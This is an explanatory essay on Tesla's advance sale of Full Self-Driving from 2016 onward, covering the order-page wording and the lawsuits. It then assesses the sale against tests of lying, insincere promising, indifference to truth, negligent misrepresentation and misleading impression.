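# Tesla's advance sale of Full Self-Driving: was it honest?

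## What Tesla sold from 2016 to 2019, and on what terms

Full Self-Driving is an optional software package for cars made by Tesla, the American electric-car company that Elon Musk runs. Tesla put it on sale in October 2016, when none of its cars could drive themselves. This was a pre-sale, meaning that buyers paid before the feature existed or worked. Tesla told them that their cars already had the necessary cameras, sensors and computer, and that the software would follow over a wireless connection. Ten years later, Tesla's American customers get a product called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and they must still watch the road while it steers. Some early buyers have sued, saying that Tesla deceived them. Tesla's defenders answer that it made a difficult bet openly and told its customers the conditions. Much of the dispute is about what Tesla offered and how it worded the offer.

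### The announcement of October 2016

On 19 October 2016 Tesla published a blog post titled "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware", which CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016) reprints in full. Tesla wrote that every car from its factory, including the Model 3, a cheaper car not yet in production, would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", with safety well beyond a human driver's. The equipment was eight cameras that saw up to 250 metres all round the car, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a forward-facing radar, and an onboard computer with more than forty times the power of the previous one. The claim that the cars had the necessary hardware is now usually called the hardware statement. It concerns the car as it left the factory, not the software Tesla still had to write, and much of the later dispute depends on that distinction.

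Musk explained the news to reporters on a call the same day, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California quotes him in its *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025), a ruling in the buyers' lawsuit. He said the cars were shipping with Level 5 hardware, "literally meaning hardware capable of full self-driving". Level 5 is the highest level on the scale engineers use for driving automation. He also forecast that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive itself from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square in New York, and then park, "without the need for a single touch". Musk repeated versions of this cross-country statement on Twitter in 2017 and 2019.

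According to Gizmodo Australia (2016), Musk told reporters that validating the software and getting regulators' approval would take some time, but that "the foundation is laid".

Tesla warned in the blog post that the new cars would temporarily lack automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane holding and active cruise control. Cars with the earlier hardware had all of these features, but Tesla first had to calibrate the new system over millions of miles of driving. CleanTechnica saw nothing odd in this, since Tesla had also sold cars with its first driver-assistance hardware many months before switching that hardware on.

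By the next day, customers could add "Full Self-Driving Capability" to a new car on the order page. Fortune (2016) reported a price of $8,000 and treated it as the first benchmark price for full autonomy. That sum covered two items, Enhanced Autopilot and full self-driving. AutoTrader.ca (2016) found them listed separately on the Canadian order page, where the Model S prices were $6,600 for Enhanced Autopilot and a further $4,000 for full self-driving. It also said that new Teslas would not drive themselves right away, because the software "hasn't caught up yet".

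### Driver assistance and self-driving

The difference between the two items is easier to see on the engineers' scale of driving automation, which was created by SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, and runs from 0 to 5. Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy's *Class Action Complaint* (2022), which the law firm filed for Tesla buyers, summarizes the levels. At Level 0 the human does all the driving, though the car may brake in an emergency. At Level 1 the car gives a little help with speed or steering. At Level 2 it can manage several tasks together, such as steering and accelerating, but the human must supervise constantly and remains responsible. At Level 3 the car takes full control in some situations, and the human need not stay alert the whole time but must take over when the car asks. At Level 4 the car does all the driving in certain places or conditions. At Level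 5 it does all the driving in all conditions and needs no human attention.

The most important difference between levels is that up to Level 2 a person drives with help, while from Level 3 the car drives at least some of the time. In a May 2018 letter about Tesla to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the Center for Auto Safety (2018), a consumer group, noted that Americans could then buy only Level 1 and Level 2 cars. By then Tesla had been taking orders for a much higher level of automation for a year and a half.

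Autopilot was Tesla's existing driver-assistance system. Tesla began fitting the hardware to the Model S in 2014 and released the software in October 2015. As Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy describe it, Autopilot combined two aids that other carmakers had already developed: cruise control that keeps a set gap behind the car in front, and steering that holds the car in its lane. Each is a Level 1 system by itself, and combining them makes a Level 2 system.

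Enhanced Autopilot was a larger version of the same thing. For $5,000, the car would change lanes without prompting, pass from one freeway to another, leave at the right exit, park itself and come out of the garage when summoned. Tesla's order page described all this as driver assistance and left the driver responsible for control of the car at all times. The page also gave December 2016 as the expected release date, subject to regulatory approval, as CleanTechnica's *Tesla Self-Driving Car Video & More Details* (2016) recorded the day after the announcement. Enhanced Autopilot was therefore also sold in advance, though Tesla expected the wait to be short and had delivered this kind of product before.

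The Full Self-Driving (FSD) package cost another $3,000. Every new car had eight cameras. Enhanced Autopilot used four of them, and the FSD package would use the other four as well. Inverse, a technology news site, reported that Tesla sold the FSD package only to people who also bought Enhanced Autopilot. Buyers could get Enhanced Autopilot alone. Briggs Matsko, one of the buyers who later sued, paid $5,000 for it on a 2018 Model X and did not buy the FSD package.

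On the engineers' scale, Tesla was offering Level 2 for $5,000 and something around Level 4 or 5 for $3,000 more. Tesla's statements differed on the exact level. On the October call Musk said Level 5. On an earnings call in May 2017 he said the cars had the sensors and computing power for "at least level 4 to level 5 autonomy". Tesla's website described full self-driving "in almost all circumstances", which is slightly short of Level 5 because that level allows no exceptions. Any of these would have made the driver a passenger for most journeys. In December 2020 Tesla's lawyers were still telling California's regulator that the features of the FSD package were Level 2.

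### The wording of the offer

Tesla has since rewritten the pages on which it made the offer, but archived copies survive. Migliaccio & Rathod's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) draws on a copy of the Autopilot page that the Internet Archive saved on 26 January 2017. The hardware statement was at the top. Further down, Tesla described the package, saying the car would be able to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". All the owner had to do was "get in and tell your car where to go". If the owner gave no instruction, the car would check the calendar and drive to the next appointment, or home if there was none.

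Tesla also said the car would choose the route, drive on city streets without lane markings, and handle traffic lights, stop signs, roundabouts and crowded freeways. On arrival, the owner could step out at the door, and the car would park itself and return when called with a tap on a phone. Owners could lend their self-driving cars to friends and family, but could earn money from them only through the Tesla Network, a service that did not yet exist and whose details Tesla said would come "next year".

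After this description, Tesla wrote that self-driving was "dependent upon extensive software validation and regulatory approval", and that approval might vary widely from place to place. It said it could not know exactly when each element would be available because that depended on local regulatory approval. Bruce Brown wrote in Digital Trends in October 2018 that Tesla had never promised a firm date for the software. That is true of the website, but Musk gave dates on calls and on Twitter.

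Tesla made these claims with varying degrees of confidence. It stated the hardware claim as a present fact, without qualification. It said the system was "designed to be able to" make the hands-off trips. It offered the safety claim as an opinion, describing "what we believe will be" odds "at least twice as good as the average human driver". It made the software's arrival conditional and gave no date. A buyer who read every line would have learned that the self-driving was not available yet, but would have had no sign that the cameras or the computer might prove inadequate, because Tesla's conditions concerned only the software and the regulators.

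These pages mattered more than a carmaker's website usually does. Tesla has no independent dealers, who might correct or exaggerate a manufacturer's claims, and it does not run television or magazine advertisements. It sells its cars through its website and its own stores, and promotes them through the site, its newsletters and events, its social media accounts and Musk's Twitter account. The US District Court found that the Autopilot page was the main source of detailed marketing information about these packages, and typically the only written one. Buyers who wanted the details had Tesla's own text, along with press coverage and other owners' accounts.

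### An order from early 2017

Thomas LoSavio, a Californian who became the lead plaintiff in the buyers' lawsuit, ordered a new Model S in early 2017. He paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot and $3,000 for the FSD package. By his own account, he had spent "considerable time exploring the Tesla website" and had seen the hardware statement there in October 2016 and again in a Tesla newsletter that November. He had also read that a Tesla would soon cross the country by itself, and took this to mean the software would reach him within a year or two.

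His $5,000 paid for highway and parking features that he would have to supervise and that Tesla had expected to start releasing about a month earlier. The $3,000 bought nothing he could use that day. The Drive, a motoring site, later wrote that the package in this form gave no extra benefit at the time of purchase, and that people bought it to secure a lower price if and when the technology came. Waiting did cost more. Enhanced Autopilot, for example, was $5,000 with the car and $6,000 afterwards.

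LoSavio also ordered just before the contract changed. For sales from 19 May 2017, the US District Court treats buyers as bound by an arbitration agreement, which sends disputes to a private hearing instead of a court, unless they opted out. David Waller, the Kentucky buyer in the 2026 case, paid $7,000 for the FSD package in June 2020. His contract gave him thirty days to opt out by mailing a letter to Tesla, and he sent one. The courts have since had to separate buyers bound by the clause from those who are not.

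### Withdrawal and return

Tesla took the FSD package off its order page almost exactly two years after the announcement. Musk wrote on Twitter on 18 October 2018 that it "was causing too much confusion". According to Green Car Reports, the removal covered every model, but buyers could still ask for the package "off menu" for a week. Enhanced Autopilot stayed on sale at $5,000.

Bloomberg's *Tesla Drops Self-Driving Option Buyers Have Been Unable to Use* (2018) said customers had been able "to pay for but not activate" the package for two years. The website text hardly changed in that time. Jalopnik, a car blog, noted that when Tesla withdrew the package, the site still told buyers to expect details of the Tesla Network "next year", as it had since 2016.

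Tesla had not given up the project. The month before, Musk had written to employees to recruit about a hundred more testers. According to Bloomberg, staff who bought one of the cars would get the package and a premium interior free, in return for 300 to 400 hours of driving feedback by the end of 2019. Electrek's *Tesla removes 'Full Self-Driving Capability' package from its options due to 'confusion'* (2018) reported that Tesla still meant to deliver the feature as originally planned, and that it would probably not sell the option again until it began releasing the feature. Electrek, which covers Tesla closely and often favorably, saw the withdrawal as a loss of confidence.

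Tesla brought the option back about four months later, on 28 February 2019. City driving was still unavailable, but the package's definition had clearly changed. Electrek's *Tesla says 'Automatic driving on city streets'* (2019) reproduces the new wording from the order page.

| | October 2016 to October 2018 | From 28 February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What the package does | Whole journeys, door to door | Highway driving from on-ramp to off-ramp, parking, and Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner |
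| City streets | Part of the description, along with traffic lights, stop signs and roundabouts | "Coming later this year" |
| The driver's part | "No action required" | "Active driver supervision" for the features now enabled |
| Conditions | Software validation and regulatory approval | Reliability far above a human's over billions of miles, and regulatory approval |
| Price with a new car | $3,000, on top of $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot | $5,000, with basic Autopilot at $3,000 |

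Most of the features on the new list, including automatic lane changes, parking, Summon and highway navigation, had belonged to Enhanced Autopilot. Tesla now moved them into the FSD package and left plain Autopilot with lane steering and cruise control. Enhanced Autopilot disappeared as a separate product until 2022. Bought with the car, the two packages still cost $8,000 together, as they had in 2016, but more of that was now for FSD. LoSavio had paid $3,000 solely for features that did not yet exist, so the price of those features was clear. A buyer in March 2019 paid $5,000 for a bundle of mostly working features, with city driving to come. That buyer could use part of the package from the first day but could not tell how much of the price was for the part that did not exist.

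The new list also included an unfinished feature. Tesla listed Summon among the current features and said a parked car would "come find you anywhere in a parking lot. Really." Electrek understood that this version was still in testing and weeks from release.

Tesla also warned more frankly than before that the features then enabled "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". But the 2019 text was bolder in one respect, because Tesla now gave a time for driving in cities, "later this year", which it had not done on the 2016 page. The US District Court found that the hardware statement stayed on the Autopilot page until August 2024, so for more than five years Tesla sold a list of supervised features while telling the same customers that their cars had all the equipment they needed to drive themselves.

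### From purchase to subscription

Tesla kept selling the package for a single payment, at prices that rose and later fell, and from 2021 it also offered a monthly subscription. By early 2026 the package cost American buyers $8,000 outright or $99 a month. On 14 January 2026 Musk announced that outright sales would end after 14 February. Engadget's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is switching to a subscription-only service* (2026) reproduces his full post, which does not explain the decision. Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026) noted that Musk's pay depends partly on the growth of the business, and mentioned a figure of ten million active subscriptions in that context.

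Subscribers pay for what the software does this month and can cancel if it disappoints them, whereas people who bought it between 2016 and 2019 paid in full for what it would do in the future. Electrek reported in 2026 that Tesla had added the word "Supervised" to contracts that some of these buyers had already signed.

Other markets followed at different times. Tessier (2026), in *Tesla passe la conduite autonome à l'abonnement*, reported the end of outright purchase in Europe. Tesla has since renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving there after German objections to the old name, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. In Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, the last day for outright purchase was 30 June 2026, as the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026) reported in *特斯拉FSD全面转向订阅制*. In early December 2026, buyers in mainland China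 could still purchase the package outright for 64,000 yuan, though the Chinese commentary account 人间百味集 (2026), in *特斯拉FSD6.4万买断或取消，拟改按月订阅*, repeated a rumour that Tesla would soon end that too.

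## What would make a pre-sale honest or dishonest

A company can honestly sell something before it exists. Theatres sell tickets for plays still in rehearsal, and builders sell flats from drawings. Tesla's early customers knew, or could easily have learned, that the cars could not yet drive themselves. If Tesla wronged them, it did so through what it told them, or left out, about the equipment already in the car and about how likely full self-driving was and when it would arrive.

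People who call the sale dishonest usually mean one or more of five things: that Tesla lied, made an insincere promise, spoke without caring whether what it said was true, negligently misstated a fact, or left buyers with a misleading impression. These five tests are ordered roughly from narrowest to broadest. The first three depend on the seller's state of mind, the fourth on the seller's evidence, and the fifth on what buyers were led to believe.

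### The lie

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying, but the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) is good enough here. To lie is to tell another person something you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. A company can lie in this sense to people it has never met, because an advertisement is a statement to whoever reads it.

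On the traditional definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that the man is somewhere else. The prisoner has lied, even though the comrade happens to be there. Someone who says a false thing in good faith has not lied. So to prove that Tesla lied about its cars having the necessary hardware, an accuser would have to show that the people responsible for the statement thought it false when Tesla published it, not just that the cars lacked the hardware.

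This test misses a lot of ordinary deceit. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him last night. Mary has not lied, but she has tried to deceive John. Philosophers call this a palter. A person can also deceive by keeping quiet, though the traditional definition doesn't count that as lying. A seller can therefore leave buyers badly mistaken without lying, by choosing true statements carefully. Tesla's condition about regulatory approval is the part of the offer most open to suspicion of paltering, because it was true as far as it went.

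### The insincere promise

The law professors Ian Ayres and Gregory Klass explain how a promise can be false in their book *Insincere Promises* (2005), and they restated their answer as draft legal rules a year later in *New Rules for Promissory Fraud*. A promise puts the speaker under an obligation, but it normally also tells the listener that the speaker intends to keep it, and an intention is a fact about the present. In another article, Ayres and Klass quote an early judge, Lord Bowen, who considered a man's state of mind as much a fact as "the state of his digestion". Somebody who promises without intending to perform has therefore misstated a fact, which American courts call promissory fraud.

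Ayres and Klass go further than the courts. They argue that a buyer cares about the seller's intentions only because they bear on whether the seller will perform, so a promise should also count as a statement about the odds of performance. They would read it as claiming at least a fifty-percent chance unless the context suggests another figure, as it often does. An opium smoker who announces that he intends to quit, for example, is less likely to follow through than a dutiful roommate who says he intends to do the dishes. If a seller states the odds outright, the promise implies nothing more about them.

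The honesty of a pre-sale depends on the odds of success when the promise is made, so neither the years of delay nor eventual success determines whether Tesla's 2016 promise was honest. Tesla made the promise again with each sale, so someone who paid in 2018, after Tesla had two years to learn how hard the problem was, may have a better complaint than someone who paid in the first week.

Under the rules Ayres and Klass propose, however, misstating the odds is fraud only if the seller knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Failure to deliver is relevant evidence but never enough on its own, since people change their minds and plans go wrong. The evidence is stronger if the seller made no preparations, knew at the time that it could not perform, or had broken similar promises without explanation. If the seller stood to gain by performing, that is strong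 evidence of sincerity. Partial performance is ambiguous, because the seller may have been making an honest effort or doing just enough to delay a lawsuit.

*The promise is the lie*, a Daily Journal guide for California litigators, uses *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996) to illustrate the evidence courts want. An employer promised a recruit a secure post and significant pay increases, although it was planning a merger that would abolish the post and its policy limited annual raises to two or three percent. A buyer who accuses Tesla of an insincere promise needs comparable evidence that Tesla knew something at the time of the sale that contradicted the promise.

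Bagchi (2008), in *The Accidental Promise*, objects that Ayres and Klass have all but abandoned intent, which matters a great deal in everyday promising. Marsili, in *Lying by promising*, stays closer to everyday practice. He argues that a promise is a lie only if the speaker does not intend to keep it or believes that he will not, and this matched the judgments of the ordinary speakers he tested. Marsili would call an over-optimistic engineer sincere. Ayres and Klass could agree, but still conclude that the engineer told the buyer something false about the odds of delivery.

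Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, thinks that a promise can be sincere and rational even when failure is a real possibility. When it is up to us whether we do something, our reasons for doing it can justify the belief that we will, even against the evidence. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, reply that responsible people in this position usually promise only to try. Marušić's defence fits a promise to give up smoking better than it fits Tesla's, since resolve cannot determine whether eight cameras and a particular computer can drive a car. Tesla could also have promised only to try, though perhaps few people would have paid $3,000 for that.

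In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, Liberman argues that doubt about outside events does not make a promise improper, but doubt about one's own strength of will does. Liberman also requires promisors to be realistic about their own abilities, and more so as the stakes rise. A teacher who promises a hundred students to grade all their papers in one day fails this condition even if she means it. For Tesla, regulatory approval was an outside event, but writing the software depended on its own abilities, so Liberman's requirement to be realistic applies to that part of the promise.

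### Indifference to the truth

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* describes a fault that is neither lying nor honest error. A liar pays attention to the truth in order to steer people away from it, while a bullshitter pays it no attention. Frankfurt calls this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit. In his example, a friend of Wittgenstein's told him after her tonsil operation that she felt like a dog that had been run over, and he answered in disgust that she did not know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt thinks Wittgenstein objected that she was not even trying to get it right. The fault is in how a bullshitter comes to say something, so what he says may still be true, just as a counterfeit may be an exact copy. Frankfurt counted advertising among the fields richest in examples.

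He later accepted that an advertiser who knows the unwelcome truth is both lying and bullshitting. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, explore one way to tell when this is so, which is to ask whether the speaker would have said the same thing, for the same reason, whatever she had believed. Louise wants to sell Tom an umbrella, so she tells him that it always rains in Chicago at that time of year, though she believes the opposite. She would have said the same thing to sell the umbrella if she had believed it, so what she says does not depend on what she thinks is true. Stokke and Fallis offer this as one of several possible views, and they concede that almost nobody says something only because it is true. A wish to sell cars is therefore not enough to show that Tesla was bullshitting.

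The question for Tesla is whether it would have made the hardware statement in the same words if its engineers had reported that the computer was too weak. This is hard to answer because it is hypothetical, but it would help to know who checked the claim before it went out and whether the wording changed when the engineering news changed. The law has no test named after Frankfurt, but the closest is reckless disregard for the truth, which can take the place of knowledge in a fraud case.

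### Negligent misrepresentation and the reasonable basis

A seller can care about the truth and believe what it says without having good grounds for it. Californian law treats a false statement of fact made without reasonable grounds for believing it as negligent misrepresentation, even if the seller was sincere. The US District Court for the Northern District of California takes this standard from a 2003 case, *Small v. Fritz Companies*. The buyer has to prove both that the statement was false and that the seller lacked reasonable grounds for believing it.

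This test applies only to statements of fact. Ayres and Klass proposed a negligence rule for promises because courts did not recognise one. So a buyer can challenge Tesla's statement about the hardware as careless, but to challenge its promise of software, he would ordinarily have to show that Tesla was insincere.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, is stricter in one respect. It requires anyone who makes an objective claim about a product to have a reasonable basis for it before publishing. In its policy statement on advertising substantiation, the FTC reasons that an objective claim implies that evidence for it exists, and that consumers would rely on the claim less if they knew there was none. An advertiser who guesses correctly has still broken the rule. Later proof does not excuse the breach, though the Commission may weigh it when deciding whether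 to bring a case.

How much evidence a seller needs depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field think is reasonable. For safety claims, the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". The hardware statement was partly a safety claim, because Tesla said the cars could drive themselves much more safely than a person could.

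It is hard to say what evidence could have met this standard in 2016. Nobody had a car that could drive itself to any destination, so Tesla could not point to a working example and show that its own cars had equal equipment. It would have had to rely on partial tests and estimates of computing power. The difficulty of proof is a reason to judge Tesla leniently, though the danger of a false safety claim is a reason not to. But Tesla could have avoided much of the difficulty by adding "we believe" to the hardware statement, as it did with its odds of a safe journey.

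### The misleading impression

The broadest test does not depend on what the seller believed or intended. Under California's consumer statutes, the test is whether the claim would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception sets out a similar test. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. Nobody has to show that the claim actually deceived a particular person.

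The FTC doesn't hold a seller responsible for every misunderstanding, such as a few people's belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a claim can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable people, even if theirs isn't the usual reading. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim, which could matter if Tesla's early customers knew more about the technology than most drivers. One sign that a feature is material, meaning that it matters to buyers, is that the product costs more with it than without it, and Tesla priced Full Self-Driving separately.

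The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, or as one court put it, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Accurate small print often fails to correct a misleading headline because many people read only the headline. In one case, though, the text of an advertisement did correct its headline, because nobody could enter the contest without reading the text. Tesla's buyers could order without passing through the Autopilot page, but the court in their case thought it reasonable to infer that almost all of them had read Tesla's description there. That inference helps both the buyers and Tesla, since anyone who read the hardware statement on that page could also have read the conditions further down.

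Part of the dispute over Tesla is about vocabulary. Many philosophers use "deceive" only for intentional acts and "mislead" for unintentional ones. The FTC uses "deception" for both, so it can find a company deceptive even when those philosophers would say it only misled people.

### Puffery and prediction

Sellers accused under any of these tests usually reply that the words were puffery or that they were an honest prediction.

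Puffery is sales talk that ordinary buyers do not take seriously, and the FTC generally leaves it alone. Some philosophers build a similar idea into the definition of lying. Thomas Carson holds that speakers lie only when they guarantee the truth of what they say, so two hardened negotiators who expect each other to misstate their best price are not lying. The puffery defence weakens as the claim becomes more specific. The FTC once rejected it for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because the seller's other exaggerated claims would lead people to take the phrase somewhat seriously. The defence is even harder to apply to Tesla's hardware statement, because the statement is about identifiable parts in a particular car and the buyer cannot check it himself.

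A defender might say that buyers knew to discount what Musk said about dates. Liberman considers a promisor so notoriously unreliable that nobody believes him. He deceives no one, but he may still owe what he promised, and others may still blame him for trying to deceive. The defence is also awkward for Tesla, which would have to argue that its chief executive's word was worth little.

An honest prediction that fails is not a misstatement, but most predictions also imply something about the present. The FTC will act on an opinion if the speaker does not honestly hold it, if it misrepresents the speaker's qualifications or the basis for the opinion, or if the listener would reasonably take it as a statement of fact. It generally treats expert opinions as statements of fact, since people are entitled to rely on them. Musk ran the company that built the car and knew far more about it than any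 customer.

A forecast may also contain a claim about the present. In May 2017, when somebody on Twitter asked about the coast-to-coast drive, Musk replied that it was still on for the end of the year and was "just software limited", and that any Tesla with the equipment fitted since October 2016 would be able to do it. The date was a prediction, but "just software limited" was a claim about cars already on the road, which was true or false when he wrote it.

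### Three statements under the tests

For each of the five tests, the table lists what an accuser would have to show about the hardware statement, the cross-country statement and the condition about approval. The last row does the same for the FTC's reasonable-basis rule.

| Test | Hardware statement | Cross-country statement | Condition about regulatory approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Tesla believed that the cameras, sensors or computer would not be enough | Musk believed that no Tesla would make the trip by the date he gave | Tesla believed that release did not depend on approval |
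| Insincere promise | The statement implied a promise to supply adequate hardware, and Tesla did not intend to keep it | Musk did not intend the trip to happen, or, for Ayres and Klass, knew or did not care that its chances were under half | The condition implied a promise to seek approval, and Tesla had no intention of seeking it |
| Indifference to truth | Tesla would have said the same, for the same reason, had it believed the hardware inadequate | Musk would have given the same date whatever the state of the software | Tesla would have printed the condition whether or not it believed that regulators stood in the way |
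| Negligent misrepresentation | The hardware was inadequate, and Tesla had no reasonable grounds for thinking otherwise | A claim of present fact inside the forecast, such as "just software limited", was false and groundless | The words stated as fact that approval was the obstacle, and this was false and groundless |
| Misleading impression | A reasonable buyer would probably think that the car needed only software, this was false, and it affected the purchase | Buyers met the forecast, and a reasonable one would probably conclude that the feature was close | A reasonable buyer would probably blame regulators for a delay that was really technical |
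| Reasonable basis | Tesla lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim, even if the claim was true | Musk had no adequate evidence for the date | Tesla had no adequate evidence for whatever the condition implied about the cause of delay |

The hardware statement is the easiest of the three to challenge, but a critic would have to establish what "full self-driving" means before showing that the equipment fell short of it.

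The cross-country statement began as a forecast about a demonstration that Tesla did not owe any customer. It came closer to a promise in May 2019, when Musk wrote that everyone with the FSD package would be able to make the trip too. Many buyers may never have seen the statement, and it cannot have misled those who did not.

A buyer can believe both that the car has the equipment and that the feature must wait for approval, as the US District Court reasoned, so the approval condition may not have been the fair warning that Tesla's defenders say it was. The court also left open whether the condition "lulled" buyers into blaming regulators for a technical delay. The condition named software validation as well as approval, which weakens that reading. But validation usually means checking something that already exists, and a buyer could easily have taken it that way.

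Suppose that everyone responsible at Tesla sincerely believed in October 2016 that the hardware was sufficient and that the software would come, but nobody had done enough work to know. Then Tesla told no lie and made no insincere promise. Whether it was indifferent to the truth depends on whether evidence against these beliefs would have changed what it said. If the hardware was inadequate, Tesla could still have misled its buyers and be liable for negligent misrepresentation. People who accept this account could still disagree about whether the sale was honest, because Tesla meant what it said but charged $3,000 on the basis of claims it had not established.

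## The case that the sale was dishonest

In the complaint that opened the buyers' lawsuit in California in September 2022, the law firm Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy alleges that Tesla and Musk "knew there was no reasonable chance" of meeting the forecasts they made in 2016. The firm says Tesla kept making such claims every year to attract press and investors, sell cars and stay out of bankruptcy.

That is hard to prove, because it depends on what a few people believed in 2016. Critics also have two arguments that need less proof. The first is that Tesla was dishonest from the first day because it sold buyers a certainty that nobody had. The second is that, even if Tesla started honestly, it became dishonest by repeating its claims as the evidence turned against them.

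Some of Tesla's best-known critics feared that drivers would trust the car too much and crash, which is a separate concern from whether the sale was honest. In July 2016 Consumer Reports, which tests products, urged Tesla to drop the name Autopilot because it encouraged people to think the car could drive itself. In 2021 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the US agency that investigates transport accidents, called the term "full self-driving" "misleading and irresponsible", as Migliaccio & Rathod recount. But a driver who always watches the road may still have paid for something he will not get. The safety complaint bears on the sale mainly because the name also described what buyers were eventually supposed to have.

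### Dishonest from the start

Without any claim about secret beliefs, the argument runs like this:

1. In October 2016 Tesla told buyers, as a present fact, that its cars had the hardware needed for full self-driving.
2. No car had yet driven itself in the way Tesla described, and nobody knew what hardware would be enough.
3. A seller who states something as fact implies that he has good grounds for it.
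4. So Tesla implied that it had grounds which it did not have.
5. Musk's dates made the feature seem close, which gave buyers a reason to pay at once.
6. Buyers paid for the package partly because of these claims.
7. So the sale was dishonest from the first day, even if Tesla believed what it said, and even if the cars do one day drive themselves.

The archived web page is nearly all the evidence that premise 1 needs, but Tesla interprets its words differently. Tesla's *Motion to Compel and Stay Pending Arbitration and Motion to Dismiss* (2022) says the cars had the hardware "to one day achieve" Full Self-Driving Capability, which it describes as Tesla's most advanced suite of driver-assistance features. On that reading, the statement was true, and Tesla fulfills its promise with every software update. It is hard to believe that anyone read it this way in 2016. Musk had said on the launch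 call that he meant Level 5, and the next day he wrote on Twitter that a Tesla would come when summoned "even if you are on the other side of the country".

An engineer might object to premise 2. People often work out in advance whether parts will be good enough, and since humans drive mostly by sight, eight cameras facing in all directions ought to be enough in principle. But this objection applies only to the cameras. How much computing power a car needs depends on the software, which Tesla had not written.

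Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy go further, saying that experts generally agree a car cannot drive itself without lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and that Tesla refused to use it because of its cost and looks. A critic would do better to leave out the lidar argument, because a single camera-only car that drives itself well would refute it without changing what anyone knew in 2016.

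Settling premise 2 would require Tesla's engineering estimates from that year. The closest thing to public proof was a video Tesla released with the announcement, which showed a car driving while the person in the driver's seat kept both hands off the wheel. The lawyers allege, based on employees' accounts, that staff had mapped the route beforehand and ran it repeatedly until they had usable footage.

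Premise 3 is the most contestable. People often state things flatly without claiming to have proof, and an overconfident salesman is not necessarily dishonest. Musk told an interviewer in December 2015, "I think we have all the pieces", and in June 2016 he called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem". He was saying this before Tesla had a $3,000 package to sell, so he probably believed it.

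A critic can answer that these remarks also show how unreliable Musk's confidence was. Ten months after he thought Tesla had all the pieces, Tesla put new cameras and a far more powerful computer into its cars. The FTC's rule that objective claims imply the advertiser has evidence for them also supports the premise, and Tesla could have presented the claim as a belief, as it did with its safety odds.

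Even if we accept premise 3, 7 does not quite follow, because someone can lack good grounds without noticing, which is careless but not dishonest. To call Tesla dishonest, a critic has to show that it knew its grounds were poor, or did not care. This is still much easier than showing that Tesla thought the hardware inadequate. The evidence would be internal doubt that the wording concealed, such as the reported objections of Sterling Anderson, who ran the Autopilot programme, to sales staff using the term "self-driving". Overconfidence is a good explanation if the engineers had studied the question and mostly agreed, but a poor one if they had argued about the claim and Tesla still printed it without a qualification.

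Tesla's lawyers have a stronger reply to premise 5. They say Tesla never promised a date for releasing the software to the public. On the launch call, Musk said approval was outside Tesla's control. Three months earlier, he had written that refining and validating the software would take much longer than fitting the cameras and computer. Buyers also had an ordinary reason to pay early, since the price would go up.

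A price rise gives a buyer a reason to hurry only if he expects the feature to arrive while he still owns the car. Had LoSavio expected to wait ten years rather than one or two, he would have had little reason to pay in 2017. But this point applies only to buyers who had seen Musk's forecasts, because the website gave no date. The rest of the argument stands without premise 5, so a careful critic would use that premise to show that some buyers fared worse than others.

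Tesla's lawyers answer premise 6 by saying that the plaintiffs knew their cars were not autonomous when they bought them. That is true, but the dispute is about what the cars could become. It is harder to show how many buyers had seen the hardware statement. In October 2026, a federal appeals court broke up the group of buyers suing together because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, there was no proof that all of them had seen it. That affects how many people Tesla wronged and whether they can sue together, but not whether the statement was honest.

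Tesla has argued in its general defense that falling short of Musk's repeated promises was only a failure to deliver on a "long-term aspirational goal" and could not be fraud (Fortune, 2023). That fairly describes the software but not the hardware, which Tesla said was already in the car.

### Honest at first, dishonest later

Even if Tesla had reasonable grounds for everything it said in October 2016, the sale could have become dishonest later. A seller makes a statement on its website anew to each person who reads it, and needs grounds for it on that day. The hardware statement stayed on the Autopilot page until August 2024. In the annual report that Musk signed in February 2019, Tesla also told investors that all its cars built since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. In January 2023, Musk said that every car Tesla sold could have the feature "just from uploading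 software".

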